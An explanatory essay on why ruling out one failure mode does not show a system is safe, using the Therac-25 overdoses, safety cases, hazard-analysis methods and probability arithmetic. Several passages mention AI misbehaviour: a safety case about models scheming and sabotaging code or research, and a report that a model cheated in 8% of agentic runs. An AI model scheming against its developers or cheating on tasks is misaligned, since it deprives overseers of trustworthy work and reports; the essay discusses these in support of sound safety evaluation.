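# Mistaking the elimination of one failure mode for evidence of overall safety

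## What ruling out a failure mode means, and the inference that goes wrong

People who build or regulate dangerous systems have to decide when a system is safe enough to use. Much of that work involves picking one way the system could do harm, looking for it, and then either fixing it or reporting that it is absent. Mistaking the elimination of one failure mode for evidence of overall safety means treating such a result as though it settled the whole decision. Engineers and physicians made this mistake long before chatbots existed, and it can now enter arguments for releasing artificial intelligence (AI) models. Fixing or ruling out one failure mode does usually justify some additional trust in the system. For example, a driver can trust a car a little more after a mechanic finds its brakes sound, even though the mechanic has not yet checked the steering.

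A failure mode is one way a system could cause harm, such as a radiation machine delivering too strong a beam or a chatbot giving a user working instructions for a weapon. Eliminating a failure mode means showing, by evidence or argument, that it is absent or acceptably unlikely. Many eliminations rest on a null result, meaning that a test or audit for the failure did not find it. For AI models, null results often come from red teaming, in which testers attack or misuse a model to bring out harmful behaviour before other people do. They can also come from an interpretability audit, in which researchers examine a model's internal computations, as well as its answers, for signs of a particular problem such as a concealed goal.

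A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim is the overall statement that the argument should support, for instance "this model is safe to release for this use". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a small example for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and it rests on three narrower claims: that the makers have dealt adequately with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Proving the pump sterile supports only the claim about infection. Even all three claims together support the top claim only if the list of hazards is complete, so Hawkins wants a safety case to show that the developers have identified every hazard as well as reduced the risk from each.

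Safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965 and have attracted AI developers since about 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that much of the AI literature departs from established practice by treating a system as safe to deploy because its developer cannot currently find anything wrong with it. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where engineers do test aircraft but base the argument for safety on design decisions made throughout development, not on the fact that the aircraft did not crash in testing. Much of the work it criticises consists of sketches and templates, so the criticism is more about how people plan to argue for safety than about any one release.

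### The form of the argument

Stripped down, the faulty inference has two premises and a conclusion:

- If failure F is present, the system is unsafe.
- F is absent.
- Therefore the system is safe.

Logicians call this inference denying the antecedent, the antecedent being the "if" part of a conditional. *Denying the Antecedent* (Stone, 2012) gives an example from a standard logic textbook: if Carl embezzled the college funds, he is guilty of a felony; he did not embezzle them; therefore he is not guilty of a felony. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because Carl may have committed a different felony, such as selling drugs to undergraduates.

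Denying the antecedent is hard to spot partly because it looks very like modus tollens, a valid form that runs "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P". Safety arguments commonly contain both. "If the failure were there, our test would have found it; the test found nothing; so the failure is not there" is modus tollens, so it is valid, although its first premise may be doubtful. The next step, "the failure is not there, so the system is safe", denies the antecedent and is invalid. In the reasoning task reported in *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants judged 94% of the simplest valid inferences correctly ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") but only 56% of those that deny the antecedent, where guessing would have scored 50%. The task had just two items of each kind, so these figures are rough.

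The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that F is the only way the system can be unsafe. The system is then unsafe if and only if F is present, so the absence of F does imply that it is safe. With several failure modes, the premise has to cover all of them. If the system can be unsafe only through F, G or H, and all three are absent, then it is safe.

Some logicians think that almost every apparent case of denying the antecedent is really a valid argument with an unstated premise. Here the premise would be that the system has no other way to cause serious harm. Stone cites a reply by the philosopher Jonathan Adler, who imagines a child reasoning that if he doesn't do his homework, his father won't let him play basketball, so once he has finished it, his father must let him play. The child may well have meant "if and only if", but he may also have carelessly reversed the conditional.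 In any case, an unsupported assumption does not improve an argument by making it valid. That seems right, and it matters more when the argument is about whether a machine is safe. The missing premise is then a factual claim about the system, often the hardest one in the argument to support, and a reader who supplies it out of charity accepts it without evidence.

Eliminating a failure mode still has value. Stone argues that denying the antecedent, though invalid, can make the conclusion more probable without proving it. Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, reply that the premises do not license the conclusion without additional assumptions. On their account, the strength of the inference depends on how closely the "if" part and the "then" part go together in fact, and the conditional does not contain that information.

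In the case of safety, the two positions are fairly compatible. If a failure mode F would certainly cause disaster, learning that F is absent is some reason to think disaster less likely, provided that eliminating F did not create another failure mode. How much less likely depends on how much of the total risk came from F, which can't be estimated from "F would be unsafe" and "F is absent".

### Where the argument slips

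Suppose a developer's red team sends a model two thousand requests for help making a dangerous pathogen and gets no usable answer. The developer writes in the release memo, "We tested for biological misuse and found none, so the model is safe to release." That sentence has three separate gaps, and a reader who objects should know which one they are objecting to.

In the memo, "not found" becomes "absent". The testers know that two thousand requests failed, but not whether a differently worded request would also fail, or one from a user with better tools and more patience. This gap comes from the limits of the search, so better testing can narrow it.

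Better testing for pathogens does not justify the inference from "this hazard is absent" to "all hazards are absent", which denies the antecedent. The same model might write effective malicious software or deceive the people who rely on it. Showing that the model is safe also requires ruling out other hazards and having some reason to think that the list of hazards is complete.

A memo that avoids the first two gaps can still contain the third. Its author might claim only that the result makes the model somewhat more likely to be safe, which is true, and then recommend release. The author has then treated some support as enough support. How much is enough depends on how bad the harm would be, who would bear it and what the alternatives are, none of which the test result establishes.

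### The Therac-25

The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Eleven went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

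The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. Making X-rays required an electron current about a hundred times stronger. The electrons struck a target to produce the X-rays, and a filter then spread and weakened the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dose many times too large. Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks, which keep the beam off until the equipment is in position. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and used software for the checks instead.

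In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's hazards with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the faults that could cause it. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. The tree included a box for the computer selecting the wrong energy, with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and another for its selecting the wrong mode, at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Based on the stated assumptions, Leveson and Turner think these boxes covered only hardware failures, and AECL gave no justification for either number. An engineer could have ruled out every fault in that tree and learned nothing about mistakes in the program, on which most of the machine's protection depended. AECL's quality assurance manager later told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they pressed him, he explained that he meant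 2,700 hours of use.

| Date | Place | What people concluded at the time | What later investigation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | AECL told the hospital's physicist that the suspected fault was impossible | An overdose; exact fault unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a microswitch | Probably a software error; exact fault unknown |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL ruled out the machine; the hospital recorded "cause unknown" | An overdose; exact fault unknown |
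| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | AECL suggested an electrical problem | A software error in data entry |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The hospital's physicist suspected an overdose and reproduced the fault | The same error |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | AECL checked the hardware for a week, then the software | A different software error |

At Hamilton, a 40-year-old woman came in for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds, and its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator, who was used to frequent, harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed after each pause until the machine locked after the fifth. A technician found nothing wrong, and six more patients were treated that day without incident. An AECL technician later estimated that the woman had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, where a typical single dose is about 200. She died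 of her cancer that November. If she had lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. Its engineers suspected that one of the three microswitches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer had briefly failed. When they wired in that error, they found that one wrong bit in the signal could leave the turntable's position ambiguous. They redesigned the signal so that it stayed clear with any one switch broken, and added a software check on the turntable's movement. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). The company wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident and could only suspect one.

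Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from the usual failure probability of a microswitch, about one in 100,000, combined with the other interlocks. Let *s* be the rate of overdoses from switch failures and *r* the rate from everything else. Before the redesign the total is *s* + *r*, and afterwards it is *s*/100,000 + *r*. The total falls by a factor of 100,000 only if *r* is zero, which means a failed switch was the only way for the machine to overdose anyone. If other causes made up even a tenth of the original rate, the machine became at most ten times safer. AECL claimed an improvement "over the old system", which a reader could take to mean the switches or the entire machine, and the second reading assumes without saying so that *r* is zero.

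AECL modified the accelerator at Yakima on 5 and 6 September 1985, and the staff there took the improvement to mean that the whole machine was safe. In December a patient developed a striped reddening on her hip, and the staff looked for causes. They ruled out her chemotherapy, and they X-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. The hospital's physicist later explained, in a report that Leveson and Turner quote, that after such an improvement in safety they did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned. AECL agreed, and in February 1986 its technical support supervisor wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients. By then two other patients had been burned, at Marietta and at Hamilton.

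This is the move from one hazard to all hazards. Besides putting a mistaken number in a letter, it led competent people who had the evidence in front of them to stop suspecting the machine. AECL had also made an earlier mistake, separate from the three slips, in never showing that the switch failed at Hamilton. Leveson and Turner think software was the likelier cause, and an FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably came from the same fault that struck Yakima in 1987, though nobody can now establish this. The redesign fixed a real weakness, but one that may never have hurt anyone.

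The clearest example of treating "not found" as "absent" is Tyler, where clinicians had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. On 21 March 1986 a patient felt something he compared to an electric shock, and the console showed "Malfunction 54", an error that the manuals did not explain. Two AECL engineers tried for a day to reproduce the error and failed. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm tested for one and found none, and the clinic resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw the same message, and a second man was burned on the side of his face. He died from the burn on 1 May, and the first man died some months later.

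The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked at the keyboard with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault depended on typing speed. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator changed "X-ray" to "electron" and returned to the command line within that time, part of the program missed the change. The turntable then went to one position while the beam settings matched another. An AECL engineer tried to reproduce the fault the next day and failed until Hager explained how fast he had to type. A day of testing by someone who typed slowly had almost no chance of finding this fault, so finding nothing was almost no evidence that the fault was absent. As far as anyone knows, the electrical test did rule out the hazard it checked for, but that hazard was not the problem.

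In September 1986, AECL told the FDA that its corrective plan improved safety by many orders of magnitude. On 17 January 1987, before the company had installed the changes, a patient at Yakima who should have received 86 rads received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April. Leveson and Turner trace this overdose to a counter. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero, and every pass through a set-up routine added one to it. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes.

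According to AECL's own quality assurance manager, the changes waiting for installation would have prevented this accident, although the company had devised them for a different fault. They included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the cause. An older model, the Therac-20, also had the Tyler error in its software. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing the machine's fuses by editing in unusual ways, but independent protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. Whether "if F is present, the system is unsafe" is true therefore depends on the rest of the system as well as on F.

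It is harder to tell whether anyone mistook "some support" for "enough support". Four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL told clinics to disable the key that moved the cursor up, and they went on treating patients while the company and the FDA argued over the plan to correct the machine. Disabling the key did make the known accident less likely. After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA decided that this was not enough, and in February 1987 it had AECL recommend that clinics stop routine use. FDA staff wrote in an internal memo that month that the plan could reasonably be expected to correct the Tyler faults, but that the agency could not claim confidence in "the safety of the entire system". With hindsight, the FDA should have stopped routine use earlier. But the machines were also treating cancer patients, and Leveson and Turner concede that there is no simple answer to when a regulator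 should forbid a device that is also saving lives.

AECL's final safety analysis of the Therac-25, finished in 1988, included a code inspection by an outside consultant. Leveson and Turner quote the company's conclusions in a sidebar, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. The inspection found no path through the program that led to wrong behaviour in beam shutoff, dose calibration, beam scanning or energy selection. AECL decided that the shutoff and calibration functions needed no further hardware interlocks. For scanning and energy selection, it accepted that the code was too complex and the time too short to have much confidence in the result, and it added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

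## Stating the safety claim and listing the ways it could be false

The developer in the pathogen example concluded that its model was "safe to release". Nobody can judge how far two thousand failed requests support that conclusion without knowing what would make it false. A reader of the memo could not tell whether the conclusion would be false if the model leaked a patient's record or helped someone break into a bank.

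David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that calling a language model safe means nothing without a specification. His main example is a metal rod, which an engineer can rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and then test. The same rod may pass at one temperature and fail at another, so whether it is acceptable depends on the job. Red teams check language models for many known failure modes, but developers have no comparable specification of what a model must and must not do, or where people should not use it.

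Readers of the essay objected that a rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, and that nobody needs a standard to see that a machine likely to kill most life on Earth is unsafe. One of them added that testers who try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail have learned something, even without a specification. These objections succeed against the essay's strongest wording, which calls testing without a standard "meaningless". Manheim then suggested a narrower version, that if nobody can say what being unsafe in some specific way would mean for a system, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way. This version seems right. It concerns what people are entitled to claim about a machine, and the machine's actual safety doesn't depend on what they claim.

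### What a testable claim contains

A top claim that someone could test names the system, its use, its users, the period it covers and the level of harm that its author would accept. Suppose a group of hospitals wants a language model to draft the letters that go to family doctors when patients are discharged. "The model is safe" is too vague to check. A better claim would be:

> When ward doctors use version 4.2 of the model with its current instructions and record-search tool, and check each letter before sending it, the model will contribute to serious injury in no more than one patient per 100,000 letters during the twelve months from 1 March.

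This claim could prove false if, for example, the doctors stop checking or the supplier replaces version 4.2 in June. It also does not cover leaked records, so the hospitals need either a second claim about privacy or a statement that they have not assessed it.

According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a safety case should state what lies inside the system's boundary, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change during the period the claim covers. In the paper's worked example, a company, RobotCorp, builds on an agent that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 model. The safety case assures only the agent as RobotCorp has configured it. It relies on the agent as supplied, the internet and the person who makes the final decision, but does not assure them.

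Developers do not always supply this information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found no definition of the system, so it was unclear what the case covered. They recommend that developers state when a case stops holding, in terms of model version, setting of use and capability thresholds. For the hospitals, a new model version or a new tool would end the claim before its stated period ran out.

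The level of harm is easy to leave vague. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives this example of an absolute claim: "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments." The claim specifies a system, a use and a setting, but it gives no time period and doesn't define "acceptably". The paper treats it as a placeholder for more specific claims. The alternative is a marginal claim, such as that X is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks and measures of consistency. Marginal claims are easier to test, but they don't cover hazards outside the chosen benchmarks, and if the previous version was dangerous, the new one may be equally dangerous.

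### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A test's name can be broader than what it measures. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index. *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. If it counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

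Artificial Analysis is open about what its index leaves out. It worked with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners to draw up a taxonomy of five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. The current index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. The taxonomy marks data protection, human–AI interaction (which includes deception and flattery), bias, malicious tool calls and sexual images made without consent as "future scope". Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It calls the current version "just a starting point" and intends to add these areas later.

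Someone choosing a model from a leaderboard may see only the words "Safety Index" and a number. That number would be nearly irrelevant to the hospitals, because drafting a discharge letter is a harmless request, and a model can comply and still leave out the patient's penicillin allergy.

How often a model refuses harmful requests reveals little about its other failures, several of which the security company Gray Swan measures separately. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and one seeking help with biological weapons has a 6.2% chance. The model also cheated in 8.0% of runs when working as an agent on ordinary tasks, which nobody could have inferred from the first two figures. The industry consortium MLCommons warns in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that its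 tests cover only the hazards listed in its standard, and that a good grade means a system presents risk similar to or lower than that of a reference set of available models, not that it is free of risk.

### How engineers list hazards

Once the claim is written down, the hospitals can list the ways it could be false. Engineers have several methods for this, and each starts from a different description of the system.

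In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each component, ask how it could fail, and trace the effects up through the system. In the hospital example, the search tool might fetch the wrong patient's record, or the screen might cut off the last line of a letter. FMEA suits equipment that breaks, and NASA long relied on it together with other qualitative methods. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency recognized the importance of fault trees and numerical risk assessment only after it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

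An analysis of parts tends to miss accidents in which no part fails. Suppose the model's letters are accurate for months, and the doctors reasonably come to trust them and begin to skim. When the model occasionally leaves something out of a letter about an unusual record, nobody notices. No component has broken, and the error rate may even be within what the designers expected. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) similarly criticizes the hazard analysis in the car industry's safety standard for concentrating on failures of individual components and neglecting interactions between the vehicle, its surroundings and the people inside.

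In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team takes the intended behaviour of each step and applies a fixed set of guide words to it: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. If the intended behaviour is "the letter lists the patient's medicines", "part of" suggests a letter that leaves one out, "as well as" a letter that adds a drug the patient never took, and "reverse" a letter that tells the family doctor to start a drug that the hospital stopped. The guide words help people think of possibilities they might otherwise miss, but they depend on the team having stated the intended behaviour correctly. This is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users keep finding new things to do with it.

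Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a top-down method that starts from the losses people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what information each controller gets back. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might omit it when it is needed, take it when it does harm, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. A doctor's approval of a letter is a control action, so the analysts would ask what happens if the doctor approves without reading. According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), engineers introduced STPA to replace older methods such as HAZOP in complex systems. STPA can find the skimming problem, but it does not rate how serious or likely each hazard is, so *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262* recommends using it alongside the car industry's existing analysis. STPA also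 depends on what the diagram includes. If the analysts leave out the family doctor who reads the letter, they will not ask what the family doctor might misunderstand.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Participants who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. They also took an average of 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree users. A comparison like this helps a team choose a method, but it cannot show how many hazards all three would miss.

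AI developers seem to use less structured methods than any of these. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that the safety frameworks of leading companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found that it listed three threat models, for sabotage of code, research and decisions, but included no log of causes and consequences and didn't argue that the three were enough. There is also disagreement about what belongs on such a list. Feakins and colleagues point out that researchers agree giving a system the wrong goal is a hazard, but it is unclear whether some safety analyses count it only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

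More systematic methods would help, but they would not prove a list complete. An engineer can check that the team considered every component in the parts list, every guide word or every arrow in the diagram. This shows that the analysis covers the description it started from, but that description may be incomplete. The Therac-25's fault tree, for instance, excluded programming errors before the analysts assigned any probabilities. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, notes that many safety arguments depend on exhaustive lists although omissions are hard to find. An expert who judges that a fault tree is complete is probably relying on memories of what earlier trees left out, and these are little help in finding a new kind of omission.

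### Why people miss what is not on the list

Psychologists have measured how poorly people notice gaps in a list of possible failures. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some groups saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone was told that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

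If people had noticed the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The figures come from the researchers' later account in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if people had fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
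| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the first pruned group should have multiplied the catch-all by six, but they did not quite double it. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see, raising the battery from 26% of failures to 43%. The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That may be slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into the catch-all, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same pruned tree, though the groups of mechanics were very small. Even so, the mechanics put the catch-all at less than half its proper size.

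In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures overall to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Leaving hazards off a list can therefore make the whole system look safer. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made that problem seem more important. A developer who divides biological misuse into ten tested categories and leaves everything else in one row may unintentionally lead readers to think that biological misuse is most of the risk.

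Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the main cause of the effect was availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes that are not on the page come to mind less easily. The study also tested whether participants were reasonably assuming that the designer of an official-looking diagram had included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree and could trace none of the effect to it. Ambiguity did add to the effect. A loose wire, for example, could belong under "battery" or "ignition", so when the ignition branch is removed, some people will sensibly put the wire under "battery". That part of the shift is not really a mistake, so the last column of the table probably overstates the right answer a little.

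If people underestimate unlisted causes because those causes do not come to mind, asking them to think of more is an obvious remedy. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988) that managers underestimated the catch-all, and that asking them to generate further causes reduced the error. But in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to generate many causes gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who had to generate only a few. Coming up with many causes felt difficult, and they took the difficulty as a sign that few others existed. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they too adjusted too little. Further experiments suggested that the feeling of difficulty mainly influences people who know little, while knowledgeable people go by the causes they recall. So the remedy is best given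 to experts, and even they should judge the catch-all by the causes they came up with and ignore how hard the task felt.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

Sometimes a team keeps looking for failure modes and finds no more. Philosophers of science have debated a similar case, in which scientists accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. P. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that history gives good reason to distrust this reasoning. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each defended a theory of heredity without conceiving of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about as well and that later scientists took seriously. Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. A safety team has the same problem, because eliminating the failure modes on its list does not rule out those that nobody has thought of.

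Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger offer a partial answer in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), which grew out of debates about theories such as string theory that physicists cannot yet test. Nobody can observe how many rivals to a theory exist. But if there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they have is more likely to be right. Failing to find a rival therefore raises the probability that there are few, and so raises the probability that the theory is right. They proved that this holds under fairly weak assumptions. Their model also includes the competing explanation that scientists found no rival because the problem is too hard for them.

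The hospital example shows how much the competing explanation matters. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that its list of serious failure modes is complete. It also does not know whether its method of searching is any good. There is a 50% chance that the method is blind to whatever is missing, and a 50% chance that it would find a missing failure mode four times in five. The team searches and finds nothing. That was certain to happen if the list was complete. If the list was incomplete, it had a 60% chance of happening (half of 100% plus half of 20%). The probability that the list is complete is now

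0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%.

The same calculation raises the probability that the method is blind from 50% to 62.5%, so the team's confidence in its method has fallen by as much as its confidence in its list has risen. If the team had known from the start that the method worked, its confidence in the list would have risen to 83%.

Failing to find further failure modes is evidence that there are none to the extent that the search would probably have found one. The physics literature takes much the same view. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) concedes that the no alternatives argument cannot be shown to give significant support alone. The argument is stronger when earlier theories that also lacked known rivals went on to make successful predictions. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) calls unconceived alternatives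 the argument's obvious weakness and likewise advises combining it with other arguments. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) is more critical and puts more weight on the principle that scientists should deliberately keep developing rival theories.

In engineering, the equivalent of those successful predictions is a record of similar systems whose hazard lists turned out to be complete enough. The makers of a new model of a familiar pump may have decades of such records, but developers of frontier AI do not, and Manheim observes that people are still discovering new classes of failure in language models. If a good AI team searches for hazards and finds nothing, that result deserves some weight, but at present probably not much.

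### Keeping the catch-all visible

Since no method closes the list, it should have a row for what is missing. The following procedure keeps that row from disappearing.

1. Write the top claim at the head of the list, with its system, use, users, period and level of harm, and put the exclusions next to it.
2. Have two teams list failure modes separately, using methods that start from different places, such as FMEA for one and STPA for the other. Ask people who know the system well to add more causes before anyone estimates probabilities.
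3. Compare the lists. If one team found 20 failure modes and the other 15, with 12 in common, they found 23 altogether. Ecologists who count animals by catching them twice would estimate the total as 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, leaving about two undiscovered. Treat this as a minimum, because a failure mode that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other.
4. Add a final row called "failure modes nobody has listed" and give it an explicit share of the risk, with reasons. The overlap between the teams and the record of past surprises are better guides than how complete the list looks. People tend to make this share too small, so a team that is unsure should choose the higher figure.
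5. Leave the row in place as the team eliminates others. If the catch-all held 20% of the original risk and the team has removed half of the remaining 80%, the total has fallen to 60% of what it was, and the catch-all now makes up a third of it.
6. When testing or use turns up a failure that was not on the list, record which method missed it and reconsider the size of the catch-all. Reopen the whole list whenever the model, its tools or its users change.

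## Working out how much one elimination should raise confidence

A team that has listed its failure modes, including an entry for those nobody has thought of, can give each entry a probability and calculate how much ruling one out should raise its confidence in overall safety. The probabilities will be rough guesses, but the calculation is still worth doing because it lets the team see how much of its confidence comes from the test and how much from the guesses.

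Suppose the developer's reviewers in the pathogen example think there is a 50% chance that the model is safe enough to release. They see a 25% chance that it would help someone make a dangerous pathogen (failure A), a 10% chance that it would write effective malicious software (failure B), and a 15% chance that it has some serious failure missing from their list. For simplicity, assume for now that the model has at most one of these failures, so the four figures add up to 100%.

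It helps to picture 100 models that all look the same to the reviewers. Fifty are safe, 25 have A, 10 have B and 15 have something else wrong with them. If the reviewers learn for certain that their model does not have A, they can cross out the 25 that do. That leaves 75 models, of which 50 are safe, so the probability that theirs is safe rises from 50% to 67%. In general,

P(safe | not A) = P(safe) / (1 − P(A)),

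where the vertical bar means "given that". The top of the fraction would normally be the probability that the model is safe and also lacks A, but a safe model lacks A by definition, so this is just the probability that it is safe. The bottom is never more than 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. So learning for certain that a failure mode is absent never lowers the probability of safety. It raises it whenever the failure had some chance of being there and safety was not already out of the question.

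The size of the gain depends on how probable the failure was beforehand. If the reviewers had given pathogen help a probability of only 1%, ruling it out would have moved safety from 50% to 50.5%. An elaborate test for a failure that nobody expected adds almost nothing to the case that the system is safe. (It may still be worth running, since a 1% chance of a catastrophe is a lot.)

Real tests also miss some failures. Suppose the red team's test has a sensitivity of 0.6, meaning it finds the failure in 60% of the models that have it, and never raises a false alarm. Of the 25 models with A, it catches 15 and passes 10. Altogether 85 models pass, and 50 of them (59%) are safe. The formula becomes P(safe) / (1 − *s* × P(A)), where *s* is the sensitivity.

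| | Before | A is certainly absent | The test for A finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| A: pathogen help | 25% | 0% | 11.8% |
| B: malicious software | 10% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Unlisted failure | 15% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

The imperfect test raises confidence about half as much as a certain elimination would, so a reader needs to know where the 0.6 came from. In the bottom two rows, which are easier to overlook, malicious software and the unlisted failures have both become more probable, although nobody has investigated either. This is because the reviewers crossed out the models with A but none of the models with B, so those with B now make up a larger share of what is left.

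Most people do not see this intuitively. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students about a lost letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. Someone opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing. *Diminishing Hopes*, on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, gives the chance that the letter is in the desk as 7/9 after one empty drawer, 2/3 after four and 1/3 after seven. The chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 1/10 at the start to 1/9, 1/6 and 1/3 at the same points. If each drawer stands for a failure mode and "somewhere else" stands for safety, a system is 67% likely to be safe once a team has eliminated seven of its eight failure modes, but the chance of the eighth has risen from 10% to 33%.

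None of the 61 students gave the right numbers, either for the desk or for an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus. Only 12 had both probabilities moving in the right direction. Two-thirds of all answers were based on the assumption that one of the probabilities stays fixed whatever the search turns up. One student wrote that the chance of the letter being in the desk "is 80%, and that's it!"

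Falk and colleagues then redrew the problem as a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that students could see the drawers that stood for "somewhere else". This time 18 of 54 students got the numbers right, and in a later survey of 109 students 56% of the answers were correct. No student in either group then solved the bus problem. So it is probably worth counting out the 100 models again for each new case rather than assuming that the lesson will carry over.

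### Raising a probability and making it high

Evidence can confirm a claim by making it more probable than it was or by making it highly probable, a distinction the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew in 1962. In the first, weaker sense, ruling out A confirms that the model is safe. But when a developer writes "our tests confirm that the model is safe", readers will usually assume the second.

Suppose the developer releases a model only if it is at least 95% likely to be safe. Ruling out pathogen help gets the reviewers to 67%. Ruling out malicious software as well leaves 65 of the original 100 models, 50 of them safe, or 77%. The reviewers have eliminated everything on their list with complete certainty but are still 18 points short. The remaining 23% is the chance of an unlisted failure, which tests for listed failures cannot reduce.

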